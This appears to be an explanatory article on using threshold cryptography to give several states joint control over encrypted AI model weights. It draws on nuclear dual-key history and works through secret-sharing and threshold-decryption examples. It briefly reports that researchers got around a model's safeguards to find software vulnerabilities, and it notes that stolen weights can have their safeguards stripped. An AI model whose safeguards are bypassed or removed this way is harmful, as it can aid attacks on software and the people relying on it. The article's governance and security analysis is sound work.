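# Threshold cryptography and multi-party key control over shared AI model weights

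## What it means to share the key to an AI model

In threshold cryptography, several parties each hold a piece of a secret, and a fixed number of them must act together to use it. Companies already protect signing keys and cryptocurrency this way. In roughly the past two years, a few writers on AI governance have suggested applying it to powerful AI models that several states would own together. They hope that no state could open such a model alone, and that no state could keep the others from using it. These aims conflict, so much of the design work is deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

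### The file and its key

A large AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly, over weeks or months on many thousands of chips, until the model's outputs are good enough. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. At one byte per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

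A model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) projects that the leading training run of 2026 will cost about $1.1 billion. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can move 500 gigabytes in under seven minutes. The copy is identical to the original, so anyone with it and enough computers can run the model exactly as its developer does. The developer may never notice, because its own file is untouched. Whoever has the copy can also change it. Many of the safeguards in deployed models are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the modified model.

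Encryption makes it possible to protect this large file by guarding a very small one. A computer first draws a random 256-bit number, the data key. A standard cipher such as AES then uses the key to scramble the weights, block by block, into a file of about the same size that looks like noise. The same key reverses the process. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 10^51 years to find the right one. The key is only 32 bytes long, or 64 characters in hexadecimal.

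Once the weights are encrypted, the file itself needs little protection. Every member of a group of states can keep a copy in its own capital, and a thief who takes one gains nothing without the key. Control of the model then depends on control of the 32-byte key, provided that nobody kept a readable copy from before the encryption and nobody saw the key when the computer generated it. Neither condition is easy to check. Encryption also protects the weights only while they are stored. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) states that training a model, fine-tuning it and running it for users all require direct access to the weights.

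### Shares, quorums and blocking groups

Suppose that Canada, Germany and Japan own a model together. Each has the encrypted file and one of three shares of the data key. They made the shares with secret sharing, a cryptographic method that lets any two shares reproduce the whole key while one alone reveals nothing about it. If they had instead cut the key into three strings of digits, each country would know a third of the key, and losing one string would make the key unrecoverable in practice.

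This is a 2-of-3 quorum. Japan cannot read the weights alone, but it can with Canada, whether or not Germany agrees. If a fire destroys Germany's share, the other two can still recover the key. Any two countries can prevent decryption by refusing to take part, which makes them a blocking group. In general, with n keyholders and a quorum of m, any n − m + 1 of them can block decryption. Lost shares have the same effect as refusals, so losing two shares in a 2-of-3 arrangement also prevents decryption.

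Changing the quorum changes how much power each country has. If one share were enough, any country could unlock the model on its own. If all three were necessary, no country could bypass the others, but each would have a veto, and losing a single share would lock the model permanently. Software that requires every party to take part already works, at least for statistics. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a medical survival analysis in which several sites pool encrypted totals, and every site must contribute a partial decryption before anyone can read them. The coefficients match those of the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10^-12, so the joint decryption has almost no effect on accuracy. However, the analysis stops if any site drops out.

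### One state decrypts, or one state withholds

A high quorum is meant to stop one member from decrypting the weights alone and keeping the benefits, or the power, for itself. In most proposals the member of concern is the United States, which has the leading companies and most of the chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a scenario in which a group of countries builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which Forethought means AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people) and the US then takes full control of the data centres.

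The opposite fear is that one member withholds the model from the rest. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They argued that states which rely on American or Chinese models risk worse service, selective withholding of capabilities or a complete cut-off. Something close to a cut-off happened seven months later.

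On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted cyber-defence partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive ordered it to suspend all access to both versions by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

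Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that weaker, publicly available models could find the same flaws, though it had an interest in making that argument. It also said the letter gave no specifics.

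The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, among other conditions, to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and he reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

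Allied governments took the episode as a warning about dependence. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council called the suspension the "kill switch" that people had been warning about. Leaders at the G7 summit in Evian discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The British defence think tank RUSI judged in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that nothing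 conclusive came of the summit.

This is partly a case for sharing keys, but the allies in June had only accounts with an American company, which ran the model on its own terms and under American law. For key shares to have helped, the allies would have needed a copy of the encrypted weights outside US jurisdiction, enough shares between them to reach the quorum without Washington, and enough chips to run the model. The chips look like the hardest to get. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to give the administration second thoughts.

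### The proposals so far

The most specific proposal for dividing a model among states, published by Forethought in January 2026, is only a few lines long. Nine countries would found a joint project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the model weights, distribute parts to each founder, and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree. The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the US.

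The wording doesn't specify what the "parts" are. If each founder received a ninth of the encrypted file, one refusal would leave the model incomplete, and the two-thirds rule could not work. The rule works if each founder keeps the whole encrypted file and holds a share of the key, which is the natural reading for anyone who wants to build the system.

There is a larger gap between the key rule and the voting rule. The US would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two thirds of all votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the US could veto any of them. It would have no veto over the key, because six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it. A state that lost the vote could therefore still decrypt them if five other founders were willing. The designers would have to decide whether to allow this. It protects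 the allies against being shut out, but Washington seems less likely to accept it than any other feature.

Forethought also wants the project's data centres, half of them in the US, to have kill switches that every founder's leadership can access. The proposal does not specify whether one leader acting alone could trigger a switch. If so, this safeguard against unilateral use would also let any founder stop the others from running the model in those data centres, even when the key rule allows them to run it.

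The voting scheme has a precedent in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that, under the interim agreements, the US began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the European members could not block them forever. However, Intelsat's members shared a service and could not copy the satellites, whereas model weights can be copied perfectly.

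The author of the January proposal presents it as work in progress from a line of research they do not plan to pursue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The draft treaty in the appendix omits both the division of the weights and the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. The proposal is still useful as a worked example because it names both the members and the threshold, which other proposals do not.

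The other proposals mostly address only one of the two fears. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body issues the decryption keys. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorise release jointly. The plan is meant to slow deployment and does not try to guarantee access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes a US-led allied project that could securely transfer the trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. Members would then be much harder to cut off, but each country with usable weights could also act alone.

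In commercial escrow, an independent third party holds an asset until the contracting parties have kept their terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes an escrow as one of several ways the US could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The US would hand money, other assets or possibly computing resources to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitments. The proposal does not place model weights or access to a model in escrow.

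Patell and Guest see serious difficulties. If the US gets its deposit back on a fixed schedule, it can wait for the last payment and then break its word. The right amount is hard to set because a sum that is large today might be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. A country with that much power might also take the deposit back by force. To address the timing problem, they suggest that the US deposit AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control. The US would use the chips remotely and never need them returned, while the host could seize or destroy them. This idea does apply to shared models, because the location of the chips affects who can run the weights as much as the location of the key shares does. They class the whole mechanism as speculative and think the US is very unlikely to agree to it today.

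No group of states is publicly known to share the key to an AI model. Abecassis and colleagues called for a multinational partnership that would build a model jointly and guarantee its members access, but this was still a proposal when Uppsala University (2026) described it in August, two months after the suspension.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports the closest thing in practice to a shared key, a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model with confidential questions about biology. Anthropic did not want to hand over the weights, and the institute did not want to hand over the questions. OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology, placed both inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Each side could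 approve or deny the computations, and the evaluation ran in under two hours. This gave the two sides joint control over the use of the model, but only for one evaluation, and the weights remained Anthropic's.

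## What dual-key missiles and coded locks gave each ally

States that want to share a model must first decide which powers each will have. A state has the power to refuse if nobody can use the model without its consent, and the power to use if it can run the model even if the others object. If one state has the power to refuse, no other state can have the power to use. Under Forethought's six-of-nine rule, no founder would have either power alone. It would take four founders to refuse and six to use the model.

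Governments have faced this choice with nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s, the United States placed warheads in allied countries for missiles or aircraft operated by the allies' forces. The allies wanted a say over weapons that could make their territory a target, while American law required the US to keep custody of the warheads in peacetime.

### Thor in Britain

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American-built Thor missiles, each with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. Under an agreement of February 1958, the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how two keys and two chains of command put this into practice. American orders went from Strategic Air Command through a US air division to the squadron, and British orders went from the Air Ministry through Bomber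 Command. The countdown took about 15 minutes, during which the crew raised and fuelled the missile. Once the authenticated launch codes had arrived, an RAF officer turned a key to start the launch and a US Air Force officer turned a separate key to arm the warhead. In principle, then, the RAF officer acting alone could launch only an unarmed missile, and the American officer acting alone could arm the warhead but not launch the missile.

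The keys were weaker than this suggests, partly because the two governments dropped an earlier safeguard, a plan to store the warheads away from the missiles. Under that plan, preparing a Thor for launch would have taken 57 hours from a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours from the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, and the RAF wanted the warheads on the missiles. The governments agreed to this in May 1960. That month, US Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that American custody would now amount to holding one of the firing keys, and that the British could claim custody on the same grounds.

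The key itself could also fail. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault on every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. Twigge and Scott think that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles in a crisis. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in the launch procedure alongside the British crew.

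The keys also controlled only the last step. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the US authorities. An adversary could have seen that as preparation for an attack, but neither government's key controlled the missiles' readiness.

Britain got its veto by owning and operating the missiles. In 1983, Lord Kennet asked in the British parliament what a similar British "finger on the safety catch" would cost for American cruise missiles (Hansard, 1983). The government replied with an estimate of what it would cost Britain to provide 160 of the missiles itself.

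The veto also did not give Britain a weapon it could count on. In 1962 the defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, argued for retiring Thor partly because it was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent". Britain relied on its own bombers and bombs for that contribution.

### Jupiter in Italy and Turkey

Italy accepted 30 Jupiters, a missile of about the same range, and Turkey accepted 15. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Bernstein, 1980) describes the arrangement with Turkey. Turkey owned the missiles, while the US owned the warheads and kept them in its own forces' custody. Soldiers of both countries manned the sites. A launch required an order from NATO's American supreme commander in Europe and the approval of both governments. Bernstein calls this a dual-veto system "in principle" and asks whether the American troops could have stopped the Turkish government, or panicking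 Turkish soldiers, from firing the missiles alone.

The Italian launch officer Fiorentino Efaicchio described his duties in *La 36ª Aerobrigata Interdizione strategica* (Mariani, 2022). During each 24-hour shift, he wore the launch key on a chain around his neck, together with a sealed clay capsule. The capsule held a leaflet with the word he needed to decode an order, which he did together with an American officer. He broke the capsule only once, on 1 April 1963, and the order was to take the missiles out of service.

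The two governments described the arrangement differently at home. In April 1959 the Italian government told parliament that the installations would be "under the exclusive control of national authorities" and that their use would need Italy's consent. De Andreis points out in *The Nuclear Debate in Italy* that Italy did have exclusive control of the bases and missiles, but the United States had custody of the warheads. The Italian government refused to give the Senate the text of the agreement.

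In Washington, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) had the opposite worry. After visiting more than 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, they warned President Kennedy about accidental and unauthorised use under a system of custody they called "fictional". According to a State Department summary of their report, the committee thought the US was in practice sharing possession of the weapons with the host countries. It wanted American custodians to have their own vehicles for evacuating the warheads and their own means of destroying them.

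Kennedy relied on those custodians at the start of the missile crisis. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22* record the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, passing on the president's instructions for the Jupiters. The Americans were not to release the warheads if the missiles came under attack, and were to destroy warheads that were "in danger of being taken by our angry allies". The message to NATO's commander, which History News Network reproduces, told the custodians to destroy or disable the weapons "if any attempt is made to fire them". Kennedy evidently did not expect a key and a treaty to stop a host that was determined to launch.

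The hosts' keys let Italy and Turkey prevent a launch, but gave them no comparable control over whether the missiles stayed. Kennedy secretly assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey's defence minister objected that removing them would damage confidence in the United States. The missiles left both countries in 1963.

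### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy was worried enough about the weapons in Europe to stop sending more until there were plans to install such locks. On 6 June 1962 he signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*. It committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would use themselves.

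The memorandum rested on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, in order of increasing difficulty:

1. stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat;
4. keep a weapon unusable after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

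Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question aside. He did not think the equipment could fully secure a seized weapon, because that required a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

Most bombs and longer-range warheads were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take one, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, the part that made the bomb operable. Troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner estimated the cost of five versions of the programme, and Kennedy chose the broadest, at $23.4 million, with completion expected in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest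 National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed in March of the next year. The Thors were about to be retired and never received the locks.

Any level of the American command could hold the code, so the lock alone did not determine who could release a weapon. Wiesner noted that in an emergency a headquarters could give the code to the American custodian at the base, which would restore the readiness and degree of control that existed before the locks. If only a distant headquarters had the code, the base would depend on a communications link that might fail in a war. Later American locks use longer codes and disable the weapon after repeated wrong entries, but someone still has to decide where the codes are kept.

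The coded locks changed only the American side of the arrangement. The US could now refuse by withholding the code, even if its officer at the base was killed or lost his key. The host could still refuse by not launching, but it did not receive the code, so it came no closer to being able to use the weapon. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Reinhardt, the American ambassador in Rome, reported that NATO's commander was willing to reach a "consent for use" agreement, which again offered only a power to refuse.

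### NATO's shared bombs today

The US still shares nuclear weapons with European allies, now as B61 bombs dropped from aircraft. It does not publish the numbers, but the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates that 100 to 120 are at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom.

Using one of these bombs would require decisions by several governments. Under NATO's stated procedure, the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, must give political approval, and the US president must authorise the use. The Americans keep the unlocking code until then. American custodians, who guard the bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, would release and unlock a weapon. The host government would have to order its own air force to fly the mission with one of its own pilots.

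Any host can prevent its own aircraft from delivering US bombs by keeping them on the ground and, depending on its agreement with the US, can also veto use from its soil. If the US president refuses, the hosts cannot use any of the bombs, even if they all agree. The president can act without the hosts because US bombers, submarines and land-based missiles can deliver other warheads.

Hosting the bombs and delivering them are separate roles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) list Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe, but count Turkey only as a host. Britain is moving towards the delivery role. According to El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026), it will buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry the American bombs. British crews will fly them, but the bombs will remain under American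 control.

American bombs may already be at Lakenheath, the base where planners once considered storing the Thor warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) found that work on the base's security perimeter was still under way, which leaves the question open. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) forecasts new storage at Lakenheath and at Marham, where the British F-35As will be based. Towfigh Nia (2026), in *NATO aims to expand nuclear deterrence in Europe amid Russian threats*, reports that additional American deployments are an option and that Poland, Finland and Lithuania could be considered as hosts if the security situation worsens.

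Allies pay for aircraft and crews, and in return they get a veto they could have had by taking no part. Bell (2022) argues in a dissertation that they still join by choice and not under pressure. He identifies cost and domestic opposition to nuclear weapons as reasons to stay out, and the threat a country faces, its alignment with the US and its standing in NATO as reasons to join. None of the reasons to join depends on being able to use a bomb when the US objects.

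### Ukraine's warheads without codes

Ukraine had nuclear weapons without any such partnership. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers were on Ukrainian territory. Thousands of shorter-range weapons were also there, but these went to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the launch codes and the command network for the strategic weapons.

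Under an agreement of 30 December 1991, the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This gave Ukraine a veto on paper, but it is not known to have had equipment that could block a launch ordered from Moscow. Britain had a much stronger position with the Thor missiles, because its own crews had to turn a key before launch.

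Accounts still differ on how long the codes would have kept Ukraine from using the weapons. Some hold that Ukraine never had usable weapons, because Kyiv would have had to replace the codes, retarget missiles that the Soviet Union had aimed at the United States, and maintain Russian-built warheads, all during an economic collapse and against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Others hold that the codes would only have delayed Ukraine, which had physical access to the weapons and many of the right engineers. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built some of the missiles, and a Kharkiv company had designed guidance systems. An often-repeated estimate is that Ukraine could have gained operational control in 12 to 18 months. Even a warhead that stayed locked contained fissile material, which a capable state might eventually have put into a new weapon.

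Nobody tested the estimate. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and the last warheads left in 1996. The second view seems safer for a designer to assume, because a state with skilled people and no inspectors to stop them has a good chance of getting past the lock if it holds the device long enough.

### From warheads to weights

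Encrypted weights are better protected than Ukraine's warheads in one way. A locked warhead already contains everything needed for an explosion, and the lock only blocks a working mechanism. An encrypted file contains no working model, so five of the nine founders could study their copies for decades and be no closer to having one. Physical possession becomes dangerous again once a machine in some country holds the readable weights.

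Shared control is easier to maintain over warheads than over model weights. The US could count its warheads, guard them and take them home. When the Jupiters left Italy, American aircraft carried the warheads away and Italian crews cut up the missile engines with blowtorches, which ended Italy's part in the arrangement. A state that has copied decrypted weights, however, keeps the model even if it returns every machine and key share. A warhead can also be used only once, so each use needs a new decision from both sides. Decrypted weights can be run any number of times, and a state that consented to the first use may never get the chance to refuse the second.

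Thor does offer a practical warning about that first decision. The two governments gave up a safeguard that added a delay of 24 to 57 hours so that the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. A shared model would create the same pressure to drop safeguards, probably sooner, because people would want to use it every day. If six governments had to approve each restart, the operators would have a good reason to keep the weights decrypted and loaded. If they did, the key shares would protect only the stored copies.

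Control over the machines would matter as much as control over the key, just as the RAF's veto was hard to bypass because the RAF operated the missiles. If six founders decrypted the weights in a data centre in Texas, the US would have the readable file within its reach. The other five, having consented once, would have no physical way to stop the weights from being used again. If the data centre were in the Netherlands, the US would be among those unable to stop a second use.

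A veto also covers only what is inside the arrangement. Twigge and Scott note that at the height of the Cuban crisis the US had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. Britain's keys applied to 60 missiles. British military chiefs expected that word of an American attack on Cuba might come as "information rather than consultation". Likewise, the other founders' veto would do little to constrain a founder that kept a second copy of the weights or trained a better model of its own.

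The largest difference is that a veto would be less useful to allies over an AI model than over nuclear weapons. An unused nuclear weapon can still deter an attack, so a host that could only refuse a launch got most of what it wanted, which was American protection and some assurance that nobody would start a nuclear war from its territory without asking. An AI model is worth very little to its owners if nobody runs it. The allies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 needed a way to keep the models running after Washington had said no, which a veto could not provide. No ally ever obtained the equivalent power to use the American nuclear weapons on its soil without Washington's consent.

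## Splitting the key: secret sharing, threshold decryption and multi-signature approval

The United States could lock its allies out of a bomb because it alone held the unlocking code. Secret sharing leaves no single holder.

Padlocks could do the same job, but they would require many locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Nine founders with a quorum of six would need 126 locks, one for every possible group of five. Only the four founders outside a group would have the key to its lock, so each founder would carry 56 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person one short number.

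### Shamir's scheme by hand

Three points determine a parabola, so a dealer (whoever splits the secret) can set up a 3-of-5 quorum by choosing a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and giving each keyholder a different point on it. Any three keyholders can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret, but two cannot, because many parabolas pass through the same two points.

The calculation keeps only remainders. In this example the dealer divides every result by 31 and keeps what is left over, so 49 becomes 18. The secret is 7, and the dealer picks the other two coefficients, 5 and 3, at random:

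f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x² (modulo 31)

| Keyholder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5x + 3x² | 15 | 29 | 49 | 75 | 107 |
| Share (remainder) | 15 | 29 | 18 | 13 | 14 |

Suppose that keyholders 1, 2 and 3 want the secret. They multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is taking part:

- keyholder 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
- keyholder 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
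- keyholder 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

Then they add the results:

3·15 − 3·29 + 1·18 = −24 = 7 (modulo 31)

Any other three keyholders get the same answer with different multipliers. Keyholders 2, 4 and 5, for example, use 24, 26 and 13. Their total is 24·29 + 26·13 + 13·14 = 1,216, which is 39 times 31 with 7 left over.

Suppose that only keyholders 1 and 2 pool their shares. They can calculate part of the sum, 3·15 − 3·29, so they know that the secret equals the third share minus 11 (modulo 31). If the third share were 18, the secret would be 7. If it were 19, the secret would be 8, and the curve 8 + 19x + 19x² also passes through both their points. For each of the 31 possible secrets, exactly one parabola passes through the two points. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 31 secrets are equally likely. A faster computer would not help them, because their two shares contain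 no information about the secret.

This depends on the remainders. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative coefficients, the same two shares would leave only five possible secrets: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

For a real 256-bit data key, the dealer replaces 31 with a prime number slightly larger than 2^256, so each share is about as long as the key. A six-of-nine quorum needs a curve with five random coefficients instead of two, and five founders together would then know no more about the key than one founder alone. Shamir also pointed out that a dealer can give some people several shares so that their participation counts for more.

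### False shares

The plain scheme works only if all keyholders report their true shares. If keyholder 3 announces 19 instead of 18, the group recovers 8, and the weights decrypt to noise. The other two cannot tell who lied. Keyholder 3 knows that its false share raised the result by 1, so it can subtract 1 and be the only one with the real key.

A dishonest dealer is worse. Feldman (1987) noted in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that authenticating every share stops keyholders from inventing values but does not stop the dealer from handing out shares that do not lie on one curve. Different quorums would then recover different secrets. A founder that dealt the shares for a jointly owned model could give the others useless ones, and they might not find out until they tried to decrypt the weights without that founder.

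Feldman's solution was a share that "proves its own validity". The dealer publishes a disguised version of each coefficient, which keyholders can use for checking but not for finding the secret. The example above can show how. If one multiplies 13 by itself repeatedly and keeps the remainder after dividing by 311, the results run through 31 different values and then repeat. Exponents of 13 therefore behave like numbers modulo 31, just as the shares do. The dealer publishes

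13^7 = 224, 13^5 = 270 and 13^3 = 20 (modulo 311).

Keyholder 3 raises 13 to the power of its share and gets 13^18 = 243. It then combines the published numbers in the same pattern as the polynomial at x = 3, where x² = 9:

224 · 270^3 · 20^9 = 243 (modulo 311)

The two results match, so the share is genuine. The false share would have given 13^19 = 49. The other keyholders can run the same check when keyholder 3 submits its share, and so detect the false one.

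With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying the 31 possible exponents until one gave 224. Real systems use groups of numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer can recover the exponent in a useful time. Cryptographers call the task of recovering it the discrete logarithm problem.

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, made secrecy independent of the discrete logarithm problem. The dealer mixes a second random number into each published value, so the values reveal nothing about the secret even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. But a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could pass off false shares as good ones. Pedersen showed that no scheme of this type, in which only the dealer sends messages, can completely rule out both leaks of the secret and false shares.

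For a model that must stay secret for decades, Pedersen's verifiable secret sharing scheme seems a better choice than Feldman's. A dishonest dealer could cheat in Pedersen's scheme only by solving the discrete logarithm problem before handing out the last share, while someone trying to recover the key from Feldman's published numbers could work on the same problem for as long as they liked.

A six-of-nine quorum also has to stay secure if five founders, a majority, are dishonest. Most research on verifiable secret sharing assumes an honest majority, according to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, mainly because with one, a corrupt recipient cannot stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. The paper proves that a variant of Feldman's scheme is secure without an honest majority. If the founders used it, one of them might still be able to disrupt the set-up.

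### Making a key that nobody knows

Even with verification, the dealer still knows the secret. Distributed key generation solves this by making every keyholder a dealer. Each keyholder picks a random number and splits it into shares for the whole group, and the key is the sum of all the numbers. Each keyholder adds up the shares it received to get its share of the key, so nobody has to calculate the key itself.

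Take the 2-of-3 quorum of Canada, Germany and Japan, again modulo 31. A quorum of two needs only a straight line, so each country picks a secret starting value and a random slope:

| Dealer and line | Sent to Canada (x = 1) | Sent to Germany (x = 2) | Sent to Japan (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: 12 + 4x | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Germany: 20 + 9x | 29 | 7 | 16 |
| Japan: 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Sum = share of the joint key | 22 | 6 | 21 |

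The joint key is 12 + 20 + 6 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31. No country has seen the other two starting values, so none knows the key. Canada and Germany could recover it together by computing 2·22 − 6 = 38, which is again 7 modulo 31.

In Pedersen's version of the procedure, each participant signs the shares it sends. Anyone who receives a bad share publishes it with the signature and stops, so the whole group can see who sent it. The joint key is random as long as one participant picks its number at random and fewer than a quorum of the others collude.

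Founders could not use this method for the data key itself, because the machine that encrypts the weights must have the whole key. They can instead jointly generate the private key of a public-key encryption scheme, in which anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the private key can decrypt. The machine encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with the founders' public key, and erases the unencrypted data key. The founders still have to trust that the machine erases it.

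### Threshold decryption

Shamir illustrated his scheme with a machine that signs company cheques. Three executives insert their cards, and the machine reconstructs the signing key, uses it and destroys it. The machine holds no secret between uses, but it briefly has the whole key during each one. If someone has tampered with the machine, it can keep a copy of the key, which can then be used to sign without the quorum.

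Threshold decryption avoids reconstructing the private key. ElGamal, a public-key scheme from the 1980s, suits it well because it uses exponents, which add in the same way as Shamir's shares. Let g be a public number, such as 13 in the example, x the private key, xᵢ keyholder i's share of it, and K the data key. All calculations are in the scheme's large group of numbers.

1. The founders publish the public key h = g^x, which they can compute from Feldman's published values without knowing x.
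2. To encrypt K, a machine picks a random number r and stores two values with the weights: c₁ = g^r and c₂ = K · h^r.
3. To decrypt, each participating keyholder uses its share to compute a partial decryption, dᵢ = c₁^(xᵢ), and sends it to the machine that is to receive K.
4. That machine raises each dᵢ to the multiplier that keyholder i would have in Shamir's scheme, and multiplies the results. The shares in the exponents add up to x, so the product is c₁^x. This equals h^r, because both are g^(rx).
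5. Dividing c₂ by h^r gives K.

With the earlier numbers, x is 7 and the public key is 13^7 = 224, working modulo 311 throughout. Suppose the data key K is 20 and r is 2. Then c₁ = 13² = 169 and c₂ = 20 · 224² = 234. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 send 169^15 = 24, 169^29 = 250 and 169^18 = 270. With the multipliers 3, −3 and 1, these combine to 24³ · 250^(−3) · 270 = 105. Dividing 234 by 105 gives 20, so the keyholders have recovered K without anyone reconstructing x.

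A keyholder could still send a false partial decryption. To prevent this, each keyholder attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a short calculation that shows the keyholder used its real share without revealing it. The other keyholders check the proof against the values published when the founders generated the key.

The private key stays secret, so the founders can use it again. *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (Pedersen, 1992) describes shared keys that a quorum can use without compromising its members' parts of the key. A project that saved a new version of its model every week could encrypt each one with the same public key, without calling the founders together. Opening any version would require six partial decryptions made for that version.

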